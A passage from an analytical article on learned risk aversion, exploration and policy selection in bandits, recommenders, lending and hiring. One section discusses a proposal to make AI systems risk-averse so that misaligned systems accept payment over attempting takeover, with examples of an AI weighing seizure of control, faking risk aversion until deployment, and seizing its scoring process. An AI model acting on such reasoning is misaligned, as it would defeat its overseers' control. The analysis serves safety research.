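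The small group is at a disadvantage in this example because the lender has less data on it, even though its loans have the same odds of repayment as any others. A study that found more mistaken refusals in small groups would therefore be evidence of selective sampling, but not of an aversion to variable results.

### Recommendation feedback loops

Recommenders have a similar problem, because they get little or no feedback on items they don't show. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. They compared four common types of recommender with one that recommended items at random and an ideal one that knew what each user would like. To measure how similar two users had become, they divided the number of items both had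 chosen by the number at least one had chosen.

Recommenders that learned only once, after 50 rounds, made similar users' choices slightly too alike at first, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained every round on data that their own recommendations had influenced, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, without a corresponding gain in value to users. The recommender that ranked items by popularity had the strongest effect on the community as a whole. Users who got less value also generally made choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour.

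Part of this result depends on the choice of user pairs. Chaney and colleagues paired users whom the recommender treated as similar, and these pairs change whenever it retrains. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that pairing users by their true preferences can lead to very different conclusions about which recommenders make behaviour more uniform. This criticism matters less for uniformity across the whole community, because Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs and found an increase in uniformity for every recommender except the random one.

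Haupt and Narayanan expect risk aversion to make content more uniform, but in this simulation content became more uniform without it. Each item had a fixed value to each user, users knew about 98% of that value before they chose, and no type of item gave noisier feedback than another. More uniform content on a real platform would therefore be weak evidence that its recommender avoids items with noisy feedback.

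#### Live experiments

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms. In the test group, the recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. The experiment divided the videos as well as the users, so each group saw only its own videos. If it had divided only the users, as an ordinary experiment does, a video discovered by one group would also have reached the other.

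Once a video had received a certain number of positive reactions, it lost this support and had to compete normally. Over the next three months, about 50% more videos in the test group than in the control group passed each of three thresholds, ranging from 10,000 to 10 million further positive reactions. Many videos could therefore succeed if they got a first audience. Ordinary experiments often find that exploration has no effect on user engagement or reduces it, because the drawbacks are immediate and the benefits appear later.

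This is good evidence that a deployed recommender can overlook valuable options. However, the test group's recommender favoured videos with little data, whether or not their feedback was noisy. The experiment also does not separate new videos that nobody has seen from videos that had an unlucky start.

More exploration is not always necessary. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live experiment in which a filter chose suitable audiences for items the system was trying out. Exploratory showings fell by 20%, users were more satisfied with the items, and the range of items the system could recommend still grew.

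Some recommenders give new items too much attention. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines a common version of Thompson sampling that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Its average estimate for an unseen item is therefore 50%, although real success rates are often very low. After n failures and no successes, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), so it falls to 1% only after 98 failures in a row. In the paper's simulation, such a system kept showing a weak new item too often. A system's starting assumptions therefore partly determine whether new items lose or gain.

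Developers can also favour lucky results when they choose between versions of a recommender. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommendations in the DASHEN app, with 1,586 completed evaluations. The system could adopt a version that scored well by luck as the baseline for later tests, which created apparent progress that could not be reproduced. This resembles keeping only the top few policies in a population, which favours policies with more variable results.

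### Hiring with an exploration bonus

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared hiring algorithms using 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and one interview in ten led to a hire.

Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 and used them to choose among 39,947 later applicants. One chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus to these estimates for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the data. Each selected as many people as the recruiters had.

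| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without bonus | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up a much larger share of the bonus algorithm's selections than their 13% share of all applications. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, these applicants still made up 14% of its selections, which was more than their share of the recruiters' selections. Adding a quota to the other algorithm lowered its estimated hire rate to about 10%, apparently because the quota fixed how many applicants from each group it had to select at any time, however strong they were.

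The algorithms' hire rates are estimates because the company had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. To compensate, Li and colleagues gave more weight to interviewed applicants whose backgrounds recruiters rarely selected. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background, for example, the result of each of those interviews counted 20 times. This method would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had screened out weak applicants using information missing from the data. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, since the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had not screened out weak applicants in this way.

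The study was also not a live trial, so the algorithms could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had selected. If an algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned the results for only those five. Li and colleagues saw no clear sign of learning in either algorithm over the 16 months of the comparison.

To study learning, they ran a simulation in which Black applicants' chance of being hired gradually rose to 100%. The algorithm with the bonus detected the change much sooner, because the other one rarely chose Black applicants and so had few chances to correct its estimates. This is the same problem as with the excluded group of borrowers. But the outcome is again a yes or a no, and the bonus depends on how unusual an applicant is, not on how variable the results are. The study therefore shows what an algorithm can miss when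 it doesn't explore, but not that it is risk-averse.

### Other explanations

If a real system chooses some groups or products less often than their average results would justify, learned risk aversion is one of several possible causes. The table shows data that could help tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Useful data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned aversion to variable results | Options with equal averages and equally large early samples, but different spreads | The system chooses the more variable option less often |
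| Popularity | Items given random amounts of early exposure | Later success depends on early exposure, even at equal spread |
| Biased labels | An independent measure of quality | The recorded outcome understates the quality of some groups |
| Deliberate risk limit | The system's written criterion, and its choices when it knows the true odds | The preference remains when the odds are known |
| Regulation | Decisions before and after a rule changes, or on both sides of a border | Choices change with the rule |

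Biased labels are a particular problem in hiring. Li and colleagues define a good applicant as one the company would hire, so their algorithms may learn the managers' prejudices along with their good judgement. If managers turn down capable people from some group, interviewing more people from that group only gives the algorithm a more precise estimate of the managers' behaviour. Job performance would be a better measure, but performance ratings can also reflect a supervisor's bias, and the company had them for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

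A bank may also deliberately limit its lending to one region because a local recession would cause many defaults at once. This is an objective-level risk preference, and exploration would not remove it. A legal limit on interest rates can have a similar effect without any risk preference. If a lender can charge at most 20% and loses the whole loan after a default, it loses money on average when more than one borrower in six defaults. Even a risk-neutral lender would therefore refuse applicants more likely than that to default.

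Differences between groups are harder to study when the records don't include group membership. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, had to infer applicants' race and gender. Errors in these inferences could hide a real difference in treatment.

Random choices would help most, because they provide outcomes for options the system would normally avoid. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. With 500 such loans, it could estimate a default rate of 10% to within about 2.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

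The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN has already collected data of this kind. For seven days, it showed each visitor three items picked at random from a set of 80 and recorded the clicks of 1,374,327 visitors, as *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) describes. The company's public data also include choices made by a learning algorithm. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) calculates that, after correcting for the algorithm's uneven choices, 100 of these records are only about as useful for evaluating alternatives as 5 random ones.

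Even the random data can't be used to test for an aversion to noise, because they record only whether a visitor clicked. To run that test, a platform would need to record something that varies in size, such as viewing time or spending. It would then need to find items with equal averages but different spreads, and show each one to the same number of people before letting the algorithm choose.

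## Designing reward-based selection among policies

Before correcting a system that avoids variable options, a designer has to decide what attitude to risk the system should have. Some corrections remove unwanted caution, while others overcorrect and make the system risk-seeking.

### Making choices risk-neutral

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections for an epsilon-greedy learner that should be indifferent to spread. One of them changes how much each reward counts. If the learner chose an option with probability π in some round and received the reward r, it records r/√π. Its estimate of the option is then

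(1/N) × the sum of all r/√π,

where N is the number of times it has chosen that option. Rewards from an option that is out of favour therefore count more. In lending, for example, the outcome of a loan that the system would normally have refused gets extra weight.

Dividing the reward by √π removes the difference in speed that caused the preference. In any round, the total for the lever that pays +1 or −1 has probability π of changing. Without the correction it changes by 1, which adds a variance of π per round. With the correction it changes by 1/√π, which adds a variance of π × 1/π = 1, whether or not the learner currently favours the lever. Dividing by π instead would add a variance of 1/π.

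The table shows the results for a learner that always explores in 10% of rounds. This learner pulls the risky lever with probability 0.95 when that lever's total is above zero and 0.05 when it is below.

| Recorded reward | Variance added per round, total above zero | Variance added per round, total below zero | Long-run share of risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.95 | 0.05 | 22% |
| r/√π | 1 | 1 | 50% |
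| r/π | 1.05 | 20 | 78% |

#### Limits of reweighting

Haupt and Narayanan prove that dividing by √π makes epsilon-greedy risk-neutral between two options that both average zero, one of them a sure payment, provided exploration fades slowly enough. The theorem gives the exploration rate as t^(½+κ), with κ between 0 and ½, but this exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. A minus sign is evidently missing, since an appendix to an earlier version of the paper has t^(−½+κ) and the simulations use t^(−0.49).

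With a rate of 1/t, the simulated learner still favoured the safe option, because a few huge corrections at long intervals do not balance out the way many small ones do. By round 5,000, the learner chooses an out-of-favour option with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so a single reward from that option counts 100 times. This is more than the typical size of the whole total, about 71, and the learner will probably not try the option in the next 5,000 rounds.

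In another simulation, adding a third option that always paid −1 brought back the preference for the safe option. Haupt and Narayanan therefore consider the restriction to two options crucial. The cause is unclear, because the third option never looks best and the risky option's total still gains the same variance in every round. The preference might therefore fade in longer runs. Several risky options would create a more obvious problem. The learner would have to compare their averages, and totals with equal variance give averages with different variances when the options have been pulled different numbers of times.

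The correction also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose one option always gives a reward of −1 and another always gives −1.1, and the learner currently favours the worse one. With 10% exploration, it records each reward of −1.1 as −1.13, but each reward of −1 as −4.47, so it continues to favour the worse option. If the designer knows the safe option's reward, subtracting it from every reward avoids this problem.

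#### Unbiased estimates and neutral choices

Dividing each reward by π removes the bias in the estimate, yet in Haupt and Narayanan's simulation it made the learner choose the risky option most of the time. (Strictly, the estimate is unbiased only if the learner divides the sum by the number of all rounds, whereas their formula divides it by the option's own pulls. Against a sure 0 this makes no difference, because only the sign matters.)

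An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true mean on average across runs. Suppose the estimate for a gamble is +0.1 in 80% of runs and −0.4 in the other 20%. It averages exactly 0, but a learner that compares it with a sure 0 takes the gamble in 80% of runs. Dividing by π has this effect because an option the learner disfavours receives rare, very large corrections, so totals are usually small and positive but occasionally large and negative. An unbiased estimate is useful for reporting what an option is worth, but neutral choices require the estimate to fall above and below the alternative's value equally often.

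#### An optimism bonus

The other correction leaves the rewards alone and adds a bonus to each option's average:

average + ρ√(log t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an option that the learner has tried ten times gets a bonus of 1.66, and one it has tried 990 times gets 0.17. Even an average of −1 is then no obstacle to another try.

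Haupt and Narayanan state that a large enough ρ makes epsilon-greedy risk-neutral for any number of equally good options, if exploration fades to zero. They adapt a proof from Kalvit and Zeevi's *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021), which first shows that each equally good option gets at least a minimum share of the rounds, and then that these options are tried nearly equally often. In simulations, ρ = 2 produced risk-neutral choices even with a third, worse option, while ρ = 0.02 did not remove the preference for the safe option.

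The bonus makes the learner keep trying an option even when it is worse. If two options differ by 0.1 on average, a learner with ρ = 2 still tries the worse one about 3,100 times in 100,000 rounds and loses about 310 points. But the bonus works for more than two options and does not depend on where zero is on the reward scale, so it is usually the better choice.

### Making a system risk-averse on purpose

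A designer can build caution into the selection criterion, but three common ways of doing so can rank the same policies differently. Suppose a steady policy always earns 4 per episode. A "jackpot" policy earns 4 in 90% of episodes and 24 in the other 10%. A "trap" policy earns 8 in 90% of episodes and loses 12 in the other 10%. The jackpot and trap policies each average 6 per episode, with a variance of 36.

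| Criterion | Steady | Jackpot | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average of the worst 20% of episodes | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Exponential utility, as an equivalent sure amount | 4 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes. The last row uses the utility function 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the return and α is 0.1. The sure amount with the same expected utility is −(1/α) log E[e^(−αG)].

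Mean minus variance does not distinguish the jackpot from the trap, because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. With a weight above about 0.056, it ranks the steady policy above the jackpot, even though the jackpot never earns less. It also penalises exploration. If one option always pays 0 and another always pays 10, a learner that tries each half the time to find out which pays more gets rewards with a variance of 25, although neither option varies. This added variance causes the larger worst-case shortfall that Vakili and colleagues found.

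CVaR avoids the trap but scores the steady policy and the jackpot equally, since the jackpot's advantage lies outside the worst 20%. It also needs a lot of data. A designer has to run about 10,000 episodes to observe 100 from the worst 1%.

The choice of policy also depends on how many episodes the designer sums rewards over. Over 100 independent episodes, the trap's total averages 600 with a standard deviation of 60. The worst 20% of these totals average about 516, so the trap now ranks above the steady policy's 400 under CVaR. Under exponential utility, the ranking stays the same for any number of independent episodes, because their equivalent sure amounts add up. 100 traps are equivalent to a sure 306, so the steady policy still ranks higher, although the traps would earn at least 400 in more than 99.9% of cases. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's purpose. A designer who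 cares about the yearly total should apply the utility function to that total and choose a much smaller α.

An explicit criterion also does not correct sampling errors. After ten tries, 35% of learners have never seen the trap lose, and for them all three criteria score it as a sure 8. The designer still needs exploration or another source of knowledge about rare losses.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

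Sometimes only the best result matters, as when a programmer can test ten candidate solutions and needs one that works. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) proposes an objective for such cases called ReMax. It scores a policy by the expected value of the best of M actions drawn from that policy, given the system's uncertainty about what each action is worth.

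In one of their examples, one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and the system believes with 75% probability that the second option is the good one. With a single attempt, it should always choose the second option, for an expected value of 0.75. With two attempts, and a probability p of choosing the second option each time, the expected best value is

0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × (1 − p²).

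This is largest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.8125. Always choosing the second option would give 0.75, because repeating the same choice doesn't help if the belief is wrong.

The objective can favour an option with a lower mean. Suppose a safe option is always worth 2, while a risky one is worth 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 1. With two attempts, the best policy chooses the risky option 31% of the time. If the risky option could never be worth more than 2, the best policy would never choose it, because it could not improve on the safe one.

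ReMax rewards uncertainty about an option's value, not noise in its payoffs. Once the system knows that the +1 or −1 lever averages 0, the lever is worth 0 even though its payoffs vary. Scoring an option by its best single payoff does reward noise. The better of two pulls of that lever averages +½, compared with 0 for the safe lever. Scoring this way has the same effect as keeping only the top few policies in a population, and it makes sense only if the system can discard bad results without harm.

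Nishimori and colleagues built the objective into PPO, the algorithm from the coin-game experiments, and allowed the number of attempts, m, to be fractional. If two options are known to be worth 0 and 1, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The best policy is still to choose the better option every time, but values of m above 1 weaken the incentive to increase p as it approaches 1, so the system commits to that option more slowly.

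On four small arcade games, the method worked best with m between 1.2 and 1.4, and it outperformed versions of PPO that use a separate exploration bonus. On Craftax, a larger survival game, it reached 11.9% of the maximum reward with m = 1.2 but only 10.8% with m = 1.4. Plain PPO reached 9.3%, and versions with a bonus for random behaviour reached between 11.7% and 11.9%.

These results show that the objective keeps a policy varied for longer, but they are weaker evidence about its attitude to risk. The game experiments did not explicitly model what the system was uncertain about. They relied instead on shifts in its value estimates during training, and Nishimori and colleagues say the resulting behaviour looked more like random variation than a planned search for information. Their method also needs a value estimate for every available action, which limits it to fairly small sets of actions.

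### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the AI research organisation Forethought, recommends deliberately making future AI systems risk-averse as a safeguard in case they turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might try to seize control, because it could otherwise achieve little of what it wants. Developers could pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on its own goals, within limits. But a system that is risk-neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything would demand more than half of everything. If each additional unit of resources mattered less to it than the one before, a small but reliable payment could be enough.

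The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. This is the exponential utility of the previous example, also called constant absolute risk aversion. It can never exceed 1, however large w becomes.

Forethought works through a case with α = 0.01. The system has a 50% chance of seizing vast resources and otherwise ends up with nothing, so the attempt has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay the promised amount x. It prefers to cooperate if

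0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

and a promise of $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this is about 10 cents a day. The result is very sensitive to trust. If the system thought payment was 60% likely, $180 would be enough, but at 50% or less no sum would be.

Because of the function's exact shape, the system's wealth does not change which gambles it accepts, so it does not take more risk as its payments accumulate. Trainers can also judge its choices without knowing how much it believes it owns. Expecting to face the same choice many times gives it no reason to become less cautious, just as the sure 400 remained preferable to 100 traps.

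Forethought points out that more caution is not always safer. A system might choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if α is 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.07. Payment can still work if α is 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, but the necessary sum rises to about $3.94 million.

#### Training on money while summing rewards

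This kind of caution need not make the system's work worse. Forethought compares such a system to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus encourages larger risks with the fund's money. One suggested training method rewards the system so that its expected utility rises linearly with its expected return.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and α = 0.01. Then a payment of −100 × log(1 − 0.5G) dollars for a return of G has this property. The system gets about $69 for a return of 1, $29 for a return of ½ and nothing for a return of 0. It values an even chance of $69 or nothing the same as a sure $29, so it remains risk-neutral about the return but is risk-averse about money. Forethought also suggests simpler methods, such as training on choices between lotteries with real prizes.

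#### Objections

The calculation is sound if the system has this utility function, so the main doubt is whether training can produce it. Developers cannot give a system a real chance to seize control during training, and in the Qwen3-8B experiments, training on small gambles carried over only partly to very large ones. A system that understands its training might also fake risk aversion until it is deployed. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a simple trait, which training might instil before a system can deceive, and that a rough approximation would give some protection. Both replies are plausible, but neither has been tested on a system that could gain from deception.

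Critics also object that payment may only postpone an attempt until the system is confident of success. Forethought accepts that the method fails for a system that is nearly certain to win, but argues that developers could use the time before a system reaches that point to buy useful work, including safety research and an honest account of the system's goals. But it is hard to pay for good research when nobody can yet tell it from bad. Deferred payments and detailed audits would help if the system trusts developers to pay years later. That trust is hard to establish because developers control most of what the system sees.

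Extreme caution can be harmful. If a system with this utility function cares about human welfare, it might refuse an instruction with large benefits because following it would slightly raise the risk of a terrible outcome. Forethought therefore advises against combining the function with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers systems that follow instructions within fixed limits.

One critic remarks that a system that seeks only a high score is naturally risk-averse. A ceiling on the score can make it so, but summing scores does not, because a system that maximises an expected sum is risk-neutral about the score. If no score can exceed 1 and the system expects 0.95 for honest work, an attempt to seize control that yields 1 or 0 is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 95%. Without a ceiling, for instance if controlling the scoring process let the system collect points forever,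 this caution would disappear. Forethought uses real resources because a system trained to care about points may also care about other things, and may be risk-neutral about those.

#### Why accidental caution is no substitute

The hot stove effect makes a learner avoid actions with noisy rewards, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones, so it is not a reliable safeguard against danger. Suppose a dangerous action usually yields 1 but has a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, for an average loss of about 4. A harmless action is always worth 1.5, but a faulty sensor reports either 3.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. After 100 tries of the dangerous action, about 90% of learners have seen only rewards of 1. Half of learners see −0.5 on their first try of the harmless action, and a greedy learner then abandons it for the dangerous one.

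This caution also disappears when the system knows the odds. A capable system planning a single decisive act might think it knows them, and it would have no disappointing past attempts to discourage it. Exponential utility, by contrast, applies to any gamble whose odds the system can estimate, including one it has never tried.

### A worked audit

An invented example shows how a designer could check a complete selection procedure. A firm has 100 policies for a warehouse robot and wants those that earn the most points in the long run, regardless of how much their earnings vary. Half are careful policies that earn 10 points a minute and never jam the robot. The other half are fast policies that earn 12 points a minute but have a 1% chance of jamming the robot each minute, and each jam takes 30 minutes to repair. The firm does not know which policies are which. It tests each one for an hour,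 stops the test at the first jam, and keeps the ten policies with the highest totals. An epsilon-greedy algorithm then chooses among those ten each day.

**Horizon.** A fast policy works for 100 minutes on average between repairs, so its long-run return is 1,200/130, or 9.2 points a minute, which is lower than that of the careful policies. The careful policies also have a higher expected total in the one-hour test, 600 points compared with 543. In a 20-minute test, the fast policies would lead by 219 to 200, because most would finish before the first jam.

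**Restarts.** The robot will go back to work after a repair, so the test should also continue after repairs and count the repair time as minutes without reward. Leaving out that time would put the fast policies ahead by 12 to 10. The firm also needs to measure how long repairs take, because the fast policies would be better if a repair took less than 20 minutes.

**Number of trials.** The careful policies have the higher expected total, but about 30 of the 50 fast ones score above 600 in the original test, so all ten survivors are fast. The table shows how longer tests change this.

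| Test | Fast policies that beat the careful ones | Fast policies in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, ending at the first jam | about 30 | 10 |
| 8 hours, repairs included | about 12 | 9 or 10 |
| 40 hours, repairs included | about 3 | about 3 |
| 160 hours, repairs included | almost always 0 | almost always 0 |

Eight hours are long enough to give the right expected ranking but too short to stop luck from deciding who survives.

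If the firm dropped only the bottom ten after the one-hour test, it would remove only fast policies that had jammed early. That would be an improvement here, but the firm would also remove them if repairs took ten minutes and the fast policies were better. Testing the survivors again is a useful check. The ten winners of the original test scored 720 each but would average 543 in a new test.

Suppose the firm has corrected the test and kept one fast policy for comparison. New equipment then cuts repairs to 15 minutes, which raises the fast policy's long-run return to 10.4 points a minute. The daily learner tries the fast policy and a careful policy for eight hours each. The fast policy has a 21% chance of earning less than the careful policy's 4,800 points, in which case the learner drops it. If the firm can replay each day's orders in an accurate simulator, it can see what the other policy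 would have earned and correct the mistake.

Without a simulator, an exploration rate of 1/t would give the fast policy only two or three random tries in the rest of the year. A constant rate of 10% would give it about 18. An optimism bonus would also help, but ρ has to match the scale of the rewards. With ρ = 2, the bonus would add at most 5 points to a daily total of around 5,000, while the fast policy's totals typically vary by about 320 points. The firm should therefore divide the rewards by their usual spread before choosing ρ. If it also wants to avoid days with many jams, it should include a penalty for them in the criterion, so that a later change to the exploration rate does not alter how much risk the robot takes.
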